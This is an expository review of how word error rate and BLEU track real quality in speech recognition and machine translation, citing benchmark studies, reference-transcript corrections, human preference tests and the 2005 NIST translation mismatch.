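Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues (2020), in *WER we are and WER we think we are*, argued that low error rates on benchmarks had given people a false idea of how well speech recognition worked. They collected 50 real call-centre conversations about travel bookings, finance, insurance and telecommunications. The recordings last 8.5 hours but contain only 2.2 hours of speech, which two professionals transcribed. The team ran three commercial recognisers on these calls and on both halves of the NIST test. For legal reasons they named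 neither the vendors nor the source of the calls.

| Commercial system | Call-centre calls | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.9% | 11.6% | 17.7% |
| 2 | 19.2% | 11.5% | 18.6% |
| 3 | 16.5% | 10.2% | 15.9% |

The best research systems of the time had a word error rate of about 5% on Switchboard, so these commercial products made twice as many errors on the same recordings. Szymański and colleagues give two likely reasons. Research teams normally feed their systems clips already cut at the right places, while the commercial systems received whole recordings and had to find the speech themselves. Research systems also use language models built from the same kind of conversation as the test.

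Comparing each product's results across the tests gives a better idea of how much Switchboard misled people about everyday calls. All three products made between 1.5 and 1.7 times as many errors on call-centre conversations as on Switchboard. CallHome, the half of the public test that got less attention, predicted commercial performance well, since the products did almost exactly as badly on it as on the real calls.

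The rates also varied by subject. One of the insurance groups had the lowest, at 14% to 17%, while bookings had rates of 21% to 22%, perhaps because callers mention many dates, places and names. Nobody measured human error on these calls, so the study can't show how far the machines were behind people. It shows that many people had overestimated the products, but because it covers only one year, it contains no evidence that the products had improved more slowly than the benchmark suggested.

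### Mistakes in the reference transcripts

Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) found in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* that the Switchboard test made machines look worse than they were. A professional linguist checked the reference transcripts against the recordings, with transcripts from four human transcription services for comparison. The script that prepared the official references had expanded every contraction, so "I'm" became "I am". The linguist listened to each case and restored what the speaker had said, which accounted for most of the corrections.

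Faria and colleagues also loosened the scoring. They stopped splitting contractions into two words, since a split could turn one mistake into two. They ignored hesitations such as "uh" and acknowledgements such as "uh-huh", because Google's service never output them. The table shows the results for IBM's 2021 research system and four commercial services.

| System | Official references and rules | NIST's 2004 rules | Corrected references | All changes |
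|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM research system | 4.6% | 4.4% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Microsoft | 8.6% | 8.0% | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| Amazon | 8.3% | 8.1% | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| Google | 11.1% | 10.9% | 8.7% | 6.4% |
| IBM Watson (older model) | 12.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% | 9.7% |

Most of the research system's improvement came from correcting the reference transcripts. Microsoft's was the only commercial service with a word error rate below 5% on whole recordings. Amazon's reached 4.3% when it was given clips cut in advance, which the research system was also given.

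The two best human transcription services had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8%, about twice that of the research system. Human transcribers often leave out stutters and filler words, which WER counts as errors. But when Faria and colleagues ignored omissions and measured only the share of transcribed words that were correct, the research system was still ahead, with 98.1% against 97.5% for the best human service. The linguist had consulted human transcripts but no machine ones, so any bias in the corrections probably favoured the human services.

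The looser rules deserve some suspicion, because excusing enough words will lower almost any error rate. Mansfield, Ng and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*, rescored Microsoft's 2016 transcripts under their own formatting rules, since they couldn't reproduce the original figures. The machine's error rate was 6.9% and the human transcribers' was 7.0%. Both rates were more than a percentage point higher than the original figures, although the transcripts hadn't changed, and the difference between them was as small as before.

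### How reference errors set a floor

Take a reference of 1,000 words with 30 of them wrong, so that even a perfect transcript has a measured WER of 3%, and a machine that truly gets 40 words wrong, or 4%. If the machine's mistakes have nothing to do with the transcriber's, about one of them will fall on a word that is also wrong in the reference. The other 39 add to the 30 reference errors, for a total of about 69 differences and a measured WER of 6.9%. In general, if r is the share of wrong reference words and e is the machine's true error rate,

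measured WER ≈ r + e × (1 − r)

If a better machine halves the true error rate to 2%, the formula gives a measured rate of 4.9%, a fall of only 28%.

The floor no longer holds if the machine makes the same mistakes as the transcriber. Suppose that 10 of the first machine's 40 errors reproduce wrong words in the reference. Those 10 count as correct, leaving 20 reference errors and 30 machine errors, so the measured WER is 5%. This could well happen on mumbled words, or when a system has learned from transcripts with the same kinds of mistakes. Training transcripts are often poor. OpenSLR, a site that distributes speech data, puts the error rate of the first transcripts of the full Switchboard collection above 10%.

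Faria and colleagues' results fit the simple formula fairly well. Correcting the references removed between 1.7 and 2.4 percentage points from every system in their table, whether its error rate started at 12% or 4%. That was 15% of the measured errors for the older Watson model and 38% for the research system, so the same flaws make up a much larger share of the measured errors in the best systems. IBM's error rate fell 22%, from 5.5% in 2017 to 4.3% in 2021. If bad references contributed 1.7 points both times, the rest of the error rate fell 32%, from 3.8% to 2.6%.

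IBM's 4.3% overstates the machine's mistakes on those 20 conversations, since the corrected figure is 2.7% even before the looser rules are applied. It also understates the errors to expect on other telephone calls, because the same system scored 6.3% and 5.2% on the 2002 and 2004 tests. People who took the Switchboard score as proof that machines could handle any conversation were overestimating them. The score was falling slowly by then, and anyone who concluded from this that little was left to gain was underestimating the progress.

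### Leaderboards in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now compare systems on collections of tests. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) scores 86 systems on 12 datasets with one set of rules. In late 2025 the best average word error rate for English was 5.63%, according to The Decoder's *Open ASR Leaderboard tests more than 60 speech recognition models*. The similarity to Microsoft's 5.8% in 2016 is not evidence of nine years of stagnation, because the recordings are different and the leaderboard drops filler words before scoring.

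The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) uses cleaned reference transcripts for two of its three tests. In February 2026, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 had an error rate of 1.6% on speech addressed to voice agents and 4.1% on earnings calls, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro led on parliamentary speech with 1.7%. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark* reports that Scribe v2 came first overall with 2.3%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 2.9%. Google had not trained Gemini specifically for transcription.

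Results are much worse for some speakers and settings. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) compared seven subtitle services on videos in standard and non-standard American English, with fairly clear sound and no background noise. Google Meet, the least accurate, had an average error rate of 31%, about five times the rate in the 2016 announcement. The researchers were looking for a realistic source of bad subtitles, so this figure represents the poor end of what people use.

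Most of the other figures for difficult speech are older and probably overstate the error rates of the best current models. Beaver (2022), in *Is AI at human parity yet?*, cites average error rates of 32% to 59% for non-native speakers on cloud services, and 14% to 18% for podcasts with native speakers. Mansfield and colleagues cite a comparison in which error rates were over 80% higher for Black speakers than for white speakers. Szymański and colleagues give a range of 46% to 73% for noisy dinner party recordings in which several people talk at once.

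Scoring rules distort error rates more in some other languages than in English. In *OpenWER*, Kuhn and Zimmermann (2026) adapted the treatment of spelling and compound words to each of 52 languages, which lowered the measured error rate by as much as 25 percentage points compared with common scoring software. In the worst cases, a recogniser may look nearly useless only because it writes as one word what the reference has as two.

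## Whether word error rate tracks what readers of transcripts notice

A correct reference makes the error count accurate, but a reader may care about only a few of those errors and never notice the rest. Sharma and colleagues ran the most direct recent test of whether people prefer the transcript with the lower word error rate (WER). They drew 1,000 comparisons from LibriSpeech, a standard collection of English audiobook recordings. Judges saw the reference beside the output of two recognisers and chose the transcript that kept the meaning better, read more fluently and was easier to understand. The 119 judges did not hear the audio and could not declare a tie. Everyone who judged a pair made the same choice in 48.1% of cases, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The results include only those pairs.

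The judges chose the transcript with the lower WER in 75.5% of these pairs. Character error rate (CER), which applies the same formula to characters instead of words, matched their choice in 86.3%. The study also tested two metrics meant to compare meanings. *Semantic Distance*, by Kim, Arora and colleagues, had introduced one of them, SemDist, because WER was sometimes a poor guide to how well software could act on a spoken request. SemDist uses a language model to turn each transcript into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, and then measures the angle between the two lists. The other metric, BERTScore, compares the transcripts word by word. The best version of SemDist did slightly better than CER, though the difference could be chance, and BERTScore never beat CER.

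The test has limits. Audiobooks are easy to transcribe, and the four recognisers had error rates of only 3.1% to 8.2%, so most pairs differed by only a few words. Dropping the pairs on which judges disagreed removed over half the data, probably including many pairs where the choice hardly mattered. The judges could also see the correct text, unlike people reading subtitles.

### Ties and disagreements

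*HATS* (Bañeras Roux, Wottawa and colleagues, 2023) is an earlier collection of the same kind of judgments for French. Its 900 comparisons use radio and television speech transcribed by much weaker recognisers, with error rates between 13% and 31%. *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models* (Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested metrics on HATS and counted ties separately. The table gives its results for the pairs on which all judges agreed.

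| Metric | Better score for the judges' choice | Tie | Better score for the other transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER | 63% | 23% | 14% |
| CER | 77% | 17% | 6% |
| Best version of SemDist | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Ties account for more than half of WER's shortfall, since two transcripts with the same number of errors get the same score. When the scores differed, WER favored the judges' choice about 82% of the time. Ties are a serious defect in a tool for choosing between two versions of a sentence, but they matter much less in a test with thousands of sentences, where two systems almost never have the same total number of errors.

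### What equal weights leave out

Character error rate (CER) probably does better than word error rate (WER) because it gives partial credit for words that are nearly right. If the reference is "the doctor examined the patients", a transcript with "patient" and one with "passions" both have a WER of 20%, but their CERs are about 3% and 13%. However, CER measures spelling, so it works only to the extent that misspelt words tend to be misunderstood. Leaving out "not" adds only a few character errors, even though it can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

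In *SMART*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a sentence in a TED talk that two commercial systems transcribed differently. One dropped the "not" from "you have not changed the story", reversing its meaning, and had a word error rate of 8.3%. The other kept the "not" but added "Uh, well" at the start, and had a rate of 16.7%. In *A Paradigm for Interpreting Metrics and Identifying Critical Errors*, Bañeras-Roux, Rouvier and colleagues (2026) corrected errors in French transcripts one at a time and measured how much closer each correction brought the transcript to the reference in meaning. On average, correcting nouns and names brought the largest gains, followed by verbs, while correcting conjunctions and pronouns made little difference. The researchers also point out that writing "state of the art" without its hyphens counts as four errors.

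A more serious problem is that modern recognisers sometimes output fluent words that nobody said, which researchers call hallucination. Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, give two examples from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. A small version turned "hungry action hippos fruit" into "Humm reaction in hippos fruit?", with a WER of 75%. A medium-sized version turned a legal citation, "patel para thirty eight page three hundred and fifty five", into "How much is the tail?", with a WER of 100%. The scores are not far apart, but a reader can see that something went wrong in the first transcript and cannot tell from the second.

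Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, had annotators mark invented text in the output of seven recognisers on 3,611 clips from company earnings calls. Word error rates for transcripts with and without inventions overlapped heavily, and some inventions occurred at a WER as low as 6.25%, or one word in sixteen. Many were trivial, such as a stray "okay" or "thank you", but a language model rated at least a quarter of each recogniser's inventions as seriously distorting the meaning. Inventions appeared in between 21% and 44% of clips, far more than in ordinary use, because the clips were those on which the recognisers disagreed most. For Whisper, *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an estimate that about 1% of transcripts contained inventions, and that some 38% of those included potentially harmful or misleading statements.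 When a clip contains no speech, WER is undefined because the reference has no words to divide by.

### Three older studies of transcripts in use

Long before these comparisons, researchers had found cases where a higher WER went with better results in the task the transcript was used for. In *Is Word Error Rate a Good Indicator for Spoken Language Understanding Accuracy*, Wang, Acero and Chelba (2003) used a program that had to identify the type of a spoken request for flight information and fill in "slots" such as the departure city. They compared an ordinary language model, which predicts each word from the two before it, with one built around the structure of such requests. They tested both models on 469 sentences, first with a commercial recogniser and then with one trained on recordings of the same kind of request.

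| Recogniser | Language model | WER | Wrong request type | Slot errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Ordinary | 8.2% | 7.9% | 11.6% |
| Commercial | Request-based | 12.0% | 5.6% | 9.8% |
| Specially trained | Ordinary | 6.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Specially trained | Request-based | 7.6% | 3.8% | 8.8% |
| None (human transcript) | – | – | 2.3% | 5.1% |

With the commercial recogniser, the request-based model made nearly 50% more word errors but understood more of the requests. Many of its extra errors were harmless, such as transcribing "a flight that flies from Memphis" as "a flight the flights from Memphis". With the better recogniser, its advantage on slots almost disappeared.

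*Why Word Error Rate Is Not a Good Metric for Speech Recognizer Training* (He, Deng and Acero, 2011) reports a similar result from translating a 31-minute English lecture into Chinese. Giving the language model more influence, so that the recogniser favoured likely English over a close fit to the sound, raised WER from 19.6% to 24.5% but improved the translation's BLEU score by 1.2 points. In one sentence where the speaker said "wanna", the transcript with "want to" had two more word errors but led to a better translation, because the translation system had learned from formal text. The study covers only 313 sentences of one lecture, and nobody rated the translations, so the evidence that they improved is a modest gain in BLEU.

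In the third study, *Automatic Human Utility Evaluation of ASR Systems* (2013), Favre, Cheung and colleagues asked 98 people to play a newly hired manager using transcripts to catch up on what three design teams had decided. They had 25 minutes for each recorded meeting, with a video and a clickable summary made of transcribed remarks. The remarks came from a human transcript or from one of four recognisers with average error rates between 27% and 49%. Participants earned points for the decisions and arguments they found and lost points for false ones. The correlation between WER and their average scores was almost zero, at 0.017.

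Participants in the experiment could listen to any passage that looked garbled, and they differed in skill and in how much they relied on the text. Even the human transcripts did not always lead to better scores. The experiment shows that people who have the recording can work around a bad transcript, but it is poor evidence about people who have only the text.

### Whether large falls in WER are real improvements

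These studies mostly compare two transcripts or two designs at one moment. WER can be unreliable for such comparisons and still be a good measure of progress over twenty years. In Wang and colleagues' table, for example, the language model with more word errors produced better understanding. But replacing the commercial recogniser with the better one lowered WER and improved understanding under both models, and the human transcript gave the best results of all.

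The largest body of evidence comes from telephone calls to automated travel agents. In *Effects of Speech Recognition Accuracy on the Performance of DARPA Communicator*, Sanders and Le (2004) analysed 533 calls from 2000 and about 1,200 from 2001, to systems built by eight research groups. For every ten-point increase in WER, the share of calls in which the caller completed the task fell by about nine points in 2000 and seven in 2001. The relation was roughly linear, with no threshold above which task completion dropped sharply. Sanders and Le had expected errors in keywords such as cities and dates to matter most, but giving those words extra weight in WER did not improve its predictions of task success. They suggest that callers notice a wrong city and correct it, and that the correction succeeds only if the system recognises the other words too.

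WER still explained only about an eighth of the variation in whether calls succeeded. In 2001, callers' willingness to use a system regularly hardly depended on WER as long as it stayed below 35%. At the same WER, more calls succeeded in 2001 than in 2000, which Sanders and Le attribute to better strategies for recovering from errors. The comparison is rough because the callers and some of the tasks had also changed. If Sanders and Le are right, the fall in average WER from 26.4% to 22.5% was a real improvement but understated how much better the whole service had become.

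The travel data can't fully separate the effect of word errors from other trouble a caller with a bad line might have. Munteanu, Penn and colleagues (2006), in *Measuring the acceptable word error rate of machine-generated webcast transcripts*, avoided this problem by producing realistic transcripts at chosen error rates. Participants used the transcripts to answer questions about recorded lectures. Their performance and their opinion of the transcripts both changed in proportion to WER, and they found transcripts with a WER of 25% or less acceptable.

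For some uses, even a large fall in word error rate brings little benefit. Allan, in *Perspectives on Information Retrieval and Speech*, reports that searching a collection of recordings loses less than 10% of its effectiveness at error rates of around 40%, probably because important words come up more than once. Speech recognition can therefore improve a lot without making search much better. Aggazzotti, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution*, found that word error rate had almost no bearing on whether software could identify the speaker from a transcript.

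A rough calculation shows why a large fall in WER is safer to trust than a small one. The harm done by errors in a hundred words is the number of errors multiplied by their average harm. If WER falls from 20% to 5%, the average error would have to become four times as harmful to cancel the gain. If it falls from 5.5% to 5.1%, an 8% increase is enough. Gu and colleagues compared seven current systems on Mandarin lessons and English talks, using a language model to decide which errors changed the meaning. The share that did ranged from 31% to 66%. A twofold difference in severity can easily reverse the order of two systems with similar WERs, but it can't cancel a fourfold fall. Ranking the seven systems by harmful errors alone gave the same order as ranking them by all errors, except that the top two changed places.

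In the same study, Whisper v3 had about twice the error rate of SenseVoice, a Chinese system (24.4% against 11.9%), yet a slightly smaller share of its utterances contained a harmful error (76% against 83%). This is presumably because its errors were bunched together. Whether one garbled paragraph is worse than a harmful error in every other sentence depends on the reader.

Invented text could also make the average error more harmful over time, since a fabricated sentence may do more damage than a dozen ordinary mistakes. There is little evidence on how often systems invent text now compared with the past. Between Whisper's second and third versions, invented text fell from 44% to 24% of cases on Barański and colleagues' difficult clips, while WER fell from 74% to 31%. This is encouraging, but it compares only two versions of one product.

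### Keeping WER and adding to it

The main advantage of WER is that anyone can check it by looking at every error behind a score of, say, 8%. A SemDist score of 0.81 doesn't correspond to anything a reader could count, and it depends on the language model and on how the program combines the model's numbers. With one model, Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues found that agreement with French judges ranged from 59% to 78% depending on how the numbers were combined. Bañeras-Roux, Rouvier and colleagues tried to make SemDist easier to interpret by counting how many words someone would have to correct before the score became acceptable, but agreement with the judges dropped from 89% to 68%, not much above the 62.5% for WER.

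Language models can also judge transcripts directly. When the human judges were unanimous, GPT-4.1 chose the same French transcript as they did 94% of the time, more often than any of the metrics. This is probably the best cheap method for choosing between two products. It is less suitable for tracking progress over decades, because companies withdraw and replace their models, and each new judge would need to rescore all the old transcripts.

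A recogniser also can't easily improve its WER by rephrasing what was said. If it turns "I ain't going" into "I'm not going", it makes two errors in three words. A metric that compares meanings may barely penalise this, which would suit someone reading meeting notes but not a court or a linguist. Favre and colleagues criticised WER but thought a better measure was unlikely to exist for transcription as a task in itself. Sharma and colleagues' results count against that view, at least for readers, but they recommend reporting CER by default, which is as simple as WER and almost as hard to game, with a meaning-based metric as a second check.

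Other proposals would report separate figures for problems that WER doesn't show. Atwany and colleagues suggest publishing the share of clips with invented text. Aksënova and colleagues recommend separate error rates for phone numbers, times and specialist terms, and for the worst 5% or 1% of recordings, since two systems with the same average can differ greatly in how badly they fail. They also describe a recogniser with a WER of 1.6% that many customers would choose over one with 1.5%, because it responds in half the time.

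## The 2005 tests in which BLEU ranked the best translations low

In NIST's 2005 test of Arabic-to-English translation, the entry that human judges rated highest ranked sixth by BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues examined this mismatch in a 2006 paper by comparing BLEU scores with average human ratings for seven entries. They measured agreement with R², the square of the correlation, which is the share of the variation in human ratings that BLEU accounts for.

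| Human rating | R² with all seven entries | R² without the top-rated entry |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| Fluency | 0.002 | 0.742 |

One outlier among seven points can greatly weaken almost any correlation, so the low figures are a poor guide to BLEU's usual performance. They do show how inaccurately BLEU ranked the best translations in the test.

The top-rated entry, LinearB, was only partly automatic. People who spoke only English chose among machine translations of each Arabic phrase and then edited the result. Callison-Burch had written the system's description for NIST, so he knew it well but was not neutral. The other six entries were phrase-based systems trained on the same translated texts, and most of their developers had tuned them with BLEU.

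The case therefore doesn't show BLEU ranking one machine wrongly against another, but it still matters for measuring progress because the editors supplied much of what the machines of 2005 lacked. A program that produced the same translations on its own would also have come sixth, and anyone following the BLEU scores would have missed the advance.

In one test sentence, Iran announces that Kharazi will boycott a conference because Jordan's king has accused Iran of meddling in Iraq. LinearB had "will not attend" where the reference had "would boycott", and two judges gave its translation 5 and 4 out of 5 for adequacy. The system that BLEU ranked second left out the boycott and got 3 and 2. Yet its translation matched 27 single words in the references, compared with 24 for LinearB's, and the two had similar numbers of longer matches.

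Giménez and Màrquez (2007), in *Linguistic Features for Automatic Evaluation of Heterogenous MT Systems*, used human ratings of six of the entries to test whether other metrics would have ranked LinearB higher. BLEU's correlation with those ratings was 0.06 when LinearB was included and 0.83 when it was left out. With LinearB included, METEOR, a metric that accepts synonyms and different word endings, did no better than BLEU, at 0.05. Metrics that compared the grammatical structure of the sentences, or who did what to whom, did far better, and the best reached 0.88. With 28 metrics and only six entries, some of the high figures may be luck, but they suggest that LinearB's sentences had much the same structure as the references, which BLEU could not detect.

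### Systran against phrase-based systems

In their second experiment, Callison-Burch and colleagues compared only machine translations. They tested Systran, a commercial rule-based system, against two phrase-based systems on French-to-English translation. They trained one phrase-based system on the whole Europarl collection of European Parliament proceedings, which has 14 to 15 million words in each language. For the other, they kept reducing the training data until its BLEU score was close to Systran's but still higher, which left 1/64 of the collection.

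Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system for adequacy and fluency, and they rated Systran far higher than its BLEU score implied. If BLEU were unbiased between the two designs, they should have rated Systran about the same as the weaker phrase-based system, or slightly lower.

The test sentences also came from Europarl, so the phrase-based systems had learned the parliament's usual wording, while Systran was built for general use. BLEU rewards a system for choosing that wording over an equally good synonym, but a human judge may not care which it uses. *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages* (Koehn and Monz, 2006) provides a way to separate this advantage from a bias against rule-based translation. The contest it describes used Europarl sentences and 29 newspaper-style editorials that the participants did not expect. The table ranks Systran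 by its average scores.

| Direction (number of entries) | Europarl: BLEU rank | Europarl: adequacy rank | Editorials: BLEU rank | Editorials: adequacy rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English (10) | 10 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| German to English (10) | 10 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| English to French (7) | 7 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| English to German (7) | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

The Europarl scores show a large discrepancy between BLEU and adequacy, even though the ranks are fairly close. From French to English, Systran had a BLEU score of 21.4, a statistical system from the University of Valencia had 24.1, and the leaders had about 30. Systran's adequacy score was only 0.27 points below the best system's and 0.68 points above Valencia's.

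On the editorials, the statistical systems lost much of their BLEU advantage. The highest French-to-English score fell from 30.8 to 22.0, while Systran's fell only from 21.4 to 19.4. In translation into French and German, BLEU's rankings now nearly matched the judges'. In translation into English, BLEU still ranked Systran eighth and ninth, although people rated it first and third. Many differences in the human ratings were within the margin of error, so the exact ranks are uncertain. Familiar wording seems to explain part of BLEU's bias, but Koehn and Monz did not think it could explain all of it. Koehn's 2007 talk *Evaluating Evaluation* still listed a "consistent bias" of automatic metrics among systems of different types.

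The next year's contest had an even larger mismatch. Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007) report in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* that Systran's entries took 32% of the first places when human judges ranked the translations and 2% when eleven automatic metrics were used. Some of Systran's translations may have been hybrids of rule-based and statistical translation, which weakens this as evidence about rule-based systems. Systran had entered jointly with the University of Edinburgh, and the accompanying paper was about using a statistical system to edit Systran's output.

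### Counting the reorderings that BLEU allows

Callison-Burch and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason to expect such failures. BLEU checks word order only within the short runs of words that match a reference. Cutting the machine's output between two neighbouring words breaks no match if no reference contains that pair, because any matching run of three or four words consists of matching pairs. Rearranging the resulting pieces in any order therefore cannot lower the score.

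A sentence of k words has k − 1 neighbouring pairs. If b of them match, there are k − 1 − b places to cut, which leaves k − b pieces. These can be arranged in

(k − b)! = (k − b) × (k − b − 1) × … × 1

ways. The result is a lower bound on the number of similarly scored versions, because it uses only the words already in the sentence. In the paper's example, a sentence about a prisoner boarding a plane, k is 18 (counting punctuation marks) and b is 10. That gives eight pieces and 8! = 40,320 orders, including one that begins "which will he was, when taken Appeared calm". For some long sentences from the system ranked second by BLEU in the 2005 test, the number exceeds 10 to the power of 73.

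The number of possible orders shrinks quickly as a translation approaches the reference. With 13 matching pairs instead of 10, the same sentence would have five pieces and 120 orders, and with 15 it would have three pieces and six orders. If all 17 pairs matched, there would be one piece and nothing to rearrange. As machine translations improve, fewer scrambled versions can therefore match their scores, provided that the improvement brings them closer to the reference. An excellent free translation may have few matching pairs, so thousands of scrambled versions of it could get the same BLEU score.

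The researchers acknowledged that they had constructed these scrambled sentences artificially, and the language model in a phrase-based system steers it away from the worst word orders. The count proves that translations with equal BLEU scores can differ enormously in quality, but it doesn't show how often the output of real systems differs in this way. The human ratings of LinearB and Systran are much better evidence of that.

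### Ideas that did not raise the score

A biased metric does more harm when researchers also use it to build their systems. A phrase-based system chooses among possible translations using a weighted sum of scores, such as how often a phrase pair occurred in the training texts and how likely the output is as English. Minimum error rate training sets the weights to maximise BLEU. If a new component improves grammar without producing more matches, giving it more weight doesn't raise BLEU, so it gets little weight and barely affects the translations. The researchers then report an unchanged BLEU score, which makes the idea look like a failure.

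Callison-Burch and colleagues suspected that this had happened to some earlier work. They suggested having human judges re-evaluate the use of syntax, the grammatical structure of sentences, and of word-sense disambiguation, in which a program uses context to decide, for example, whether "bank" means a lender or the side of a river.

The best support for their suspicion is an experiment on syntax in *Syntax-based Language Models for Statistical Machine Translation* (2003). Charniak, Knight and Yamada translated 347 short Chinese news sentences with three systems and sorted the results by grammar and meaning. The first two systems in the table differ mainly in the language model, since one scored whole sentence structures and the other scored only runs of three words.

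| System | Right in grammar and meaning | Right in meaning only | Right in grammar only | Wrong in both | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax-based language model | 45 | 70 | 67 | 164 | 0.072 |
| Ordinary language model | 31 | 87 | 19 | 209 | 0.103 |
| Older word-based system | 26 | 87 | 11 | 223 | 0.072 |

The syntax-based language model produced 45% more perfect translations than the ordinary one, but its BLEU score was 30% lower. Part of the drop came from 14 sentences that the ordinary model could handle but for which the new system returned nothing. However, leaving out 4% of the text would lower the score by only about 4% through the brevity penalty. The BLEU score clearly did not reflect an improvement in grammar. Whether the translations were better overall is less clear, because about the same number kept the meaning (115 against 118), and the new system produced many more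 well-formed sentences with the wrong meaning. Someone who wanted to publish translations without editing them would have preferred the syntax-based model, while a reader looking for facts might have found it more misleading.

Syntax-based systems could still score well on BLEU, and later ones did. In *SPMT* (2006), Marcu, Wang and colleagues beat a strong phrase-based system by 2.64 BLEU points on Chinese-to-English news, and human judges also preferred their translations.

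The history of word-sense disambiguation supports the suspicion even less. In 2005 Marine Carpuat and Dekai Wu added a standard disambiguation program to a translation system and found that BLEU fell slightly. Two years later, in *Improving Statistical Machine Translation using Word Sense Disambiguation*, they redesigned the program to fit phrase-based translation. The new version chose among the same phrases as the translation system, instead of dictionary senses of single words, and learned from the same texts. BLEU rose from 20.4 to 20.9 on a large news test and by 0.2 to 1.1 points on three tests of travel conversation. Seven other automatic scores improved too. *Word Sense Disambiguation Improves Statistical Machine Translation* (Chan, Ng and Chiang, 2007), from another laboratory, also found that disambiguation improved translation.

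These results vindicate the idea but not the complaint about BLEU. The 2005 version probably failed because it fitted badly into the translation system, and a better design later raised BLEU scores. Carpuat and Wu reported only automatic scores, so their experiments don't show how much readers would have noticed. Looking only at ideas that were later revived also introduces a bias, because if a low BLEU score led researchers to abandon a good idea permanently, no later success would reveal the mistake.

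### Where BLEU worked well enough

Despite their criticism, Callison-Burch and colleagues still considered BLEU suitable for tracking broad, gradual changes to one system and for comparing systems of similar design, such as two phrase-based ones. They even accepted it as a training target until someone found a better metric. They advised against using it to compare very different designs, to look for improvements it measures poorly, or to detect corrections that affect only a few sentences in a test.

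In 2005, BLEU agreed well with the judges once LinearB was excluded. In the 2006 contest, every Spanish-to-English entry was statistical, and Giménez and Màrquez found that BLEU's correlation with human judgments was 0.89 on Europarl and 0.87 on the editorials. A BLEU curve is therefore much more trustworthy when it follows one phrase-based system through successive improvements than when it continues across a change of method.

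Even so, the agreement varied a lot from one contest to the next. In 2018, Reiter collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human judgments from 34 papers for *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*. He treated BLEU like an indirect measure in medicine, such as the amount of virus in a patient's blood, which is useful only if it predicts how the patient will fare. He used a medical scale that rates a correlation as high from 0.85, medium from 0.70 and low below that. Most correlations for whole translation systems were medium or high, but those for individual texts were poor.

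For German-to-English news translation at WMT, BLEU's correlation with human judgments ranged from 0.12 in 2008 to 0.90 in 2013. For English-to-German, it was −0.43 in 2009, meaning BLEU tended to give worse systems higher scores, then 0.83 in 2013 and 0.22 in 2014. Every figure from 2007 to 2012 was low or negative in both directions. The correlation can be low in a given year because the systems entered are close in quality, so BLEU may still have reflected larger improvements over several years. Given these correlations, though, a small difference in BLEU is weak evidence that one system is better than another.

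Reiter concluded that developers could use BLEU to reject bad ideas, but that a paper should not rely mainly on it to prove that a new method works. Almost none of the studies he reviewed had compared BLEU scores with how useful the systems were for a real task. He also could not test whether BLEU favoured certain technologies, because many papers did not describe how the competing systems worked. He worried most about possible bias against neural translation, because its more natural wording sometimes did not raise its BLEU score.

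## Whether phrase-based translation had stalled before neural systems

Even BLEU's critics trusted it to track small changes to similar systems, and most machine translation research between 2007 and 2012 made small changes to phrase-based systems. At WMT, the yearly translation contest, the best entry's average BLEU score across seven language directions rose from 25.6 in 2007 to 27.7 in 2012, which looks close to a standstill.

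### What people said at the time

Claims from those years that machine translation had stopped improving are much harder to find than similar claims about speech recognition. The closest is in a December 2010 newspaper feature, *Finally, you are speaking my language* (Adams, 2010). In it, Andreas Zollmann of Google Translate said that each doubling of the translated text fed into the system had improved its output by about 0.5%. He added that there was not much more text in the world to use, so researchers would have to add other methods, including grammatical rules. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter went further and called the service "doomed to the same kind of failure for ever" because it made no attempt to understand anything. The linguist Nicholas Ostler, however, said that it was much better than it used to be and would no doubt keep improving.

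A month later, a blogger at the translation company Asia Online discussed Zollmann's remark in *The End of the Road for “The More Data The Better” Assumption?* (2011). The blogger thought that extra data might have stopped helping for French, Spanish and Portuguese, but wrote that machine translation was still making great progress. Asia Online sold customised systems and had long argued that clean data mattered more than large amounts of data, so it had a commercial interest in the argument.

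Zollmann was describing how one source of improvement had run out, and Hofstadter expected a ceiling regardless of how the scores changed. Neither cited a curve or said that progress had already stopped.

There was no good record of translation quality over time to show whether phrase-based systems had stalled. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2012) complained in *Measurement of Progress in Machine Translation* that the field had no means of comparing quality across years. The same problem had appeared in the ALPAC report of 1966, which printed samples of recent machine translation and described samples from ten years earlier as more readable. The earlier systems, however, had been translating simple, selected text.

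WMT had the same difficulty. Its early contests used parliamentary proceedings and editorials. *Ten Years of WMT Evaluation Campaigns* (Bojar, Federmann and colleagues, 2016) reports that from 2009 the organisers collected news articles and had them translated for the contest. The judges mostly ranked each year's entries only against each other, and their agreement fell from 0.44 in 2010 to 0.28 in 2012, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

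### Rating the winners of 2007 and 2012 together

Two years later, the same Melbourne group made the missing comparison. For *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?* (2014), Graham, Baldwin and colleagues had people rate, in one experiment, the translations that the best WMT systems had produced in 2007 and 2012. The experiment covered translation between English and each of German, French and Spanish, in both directions, and from Czech into English.

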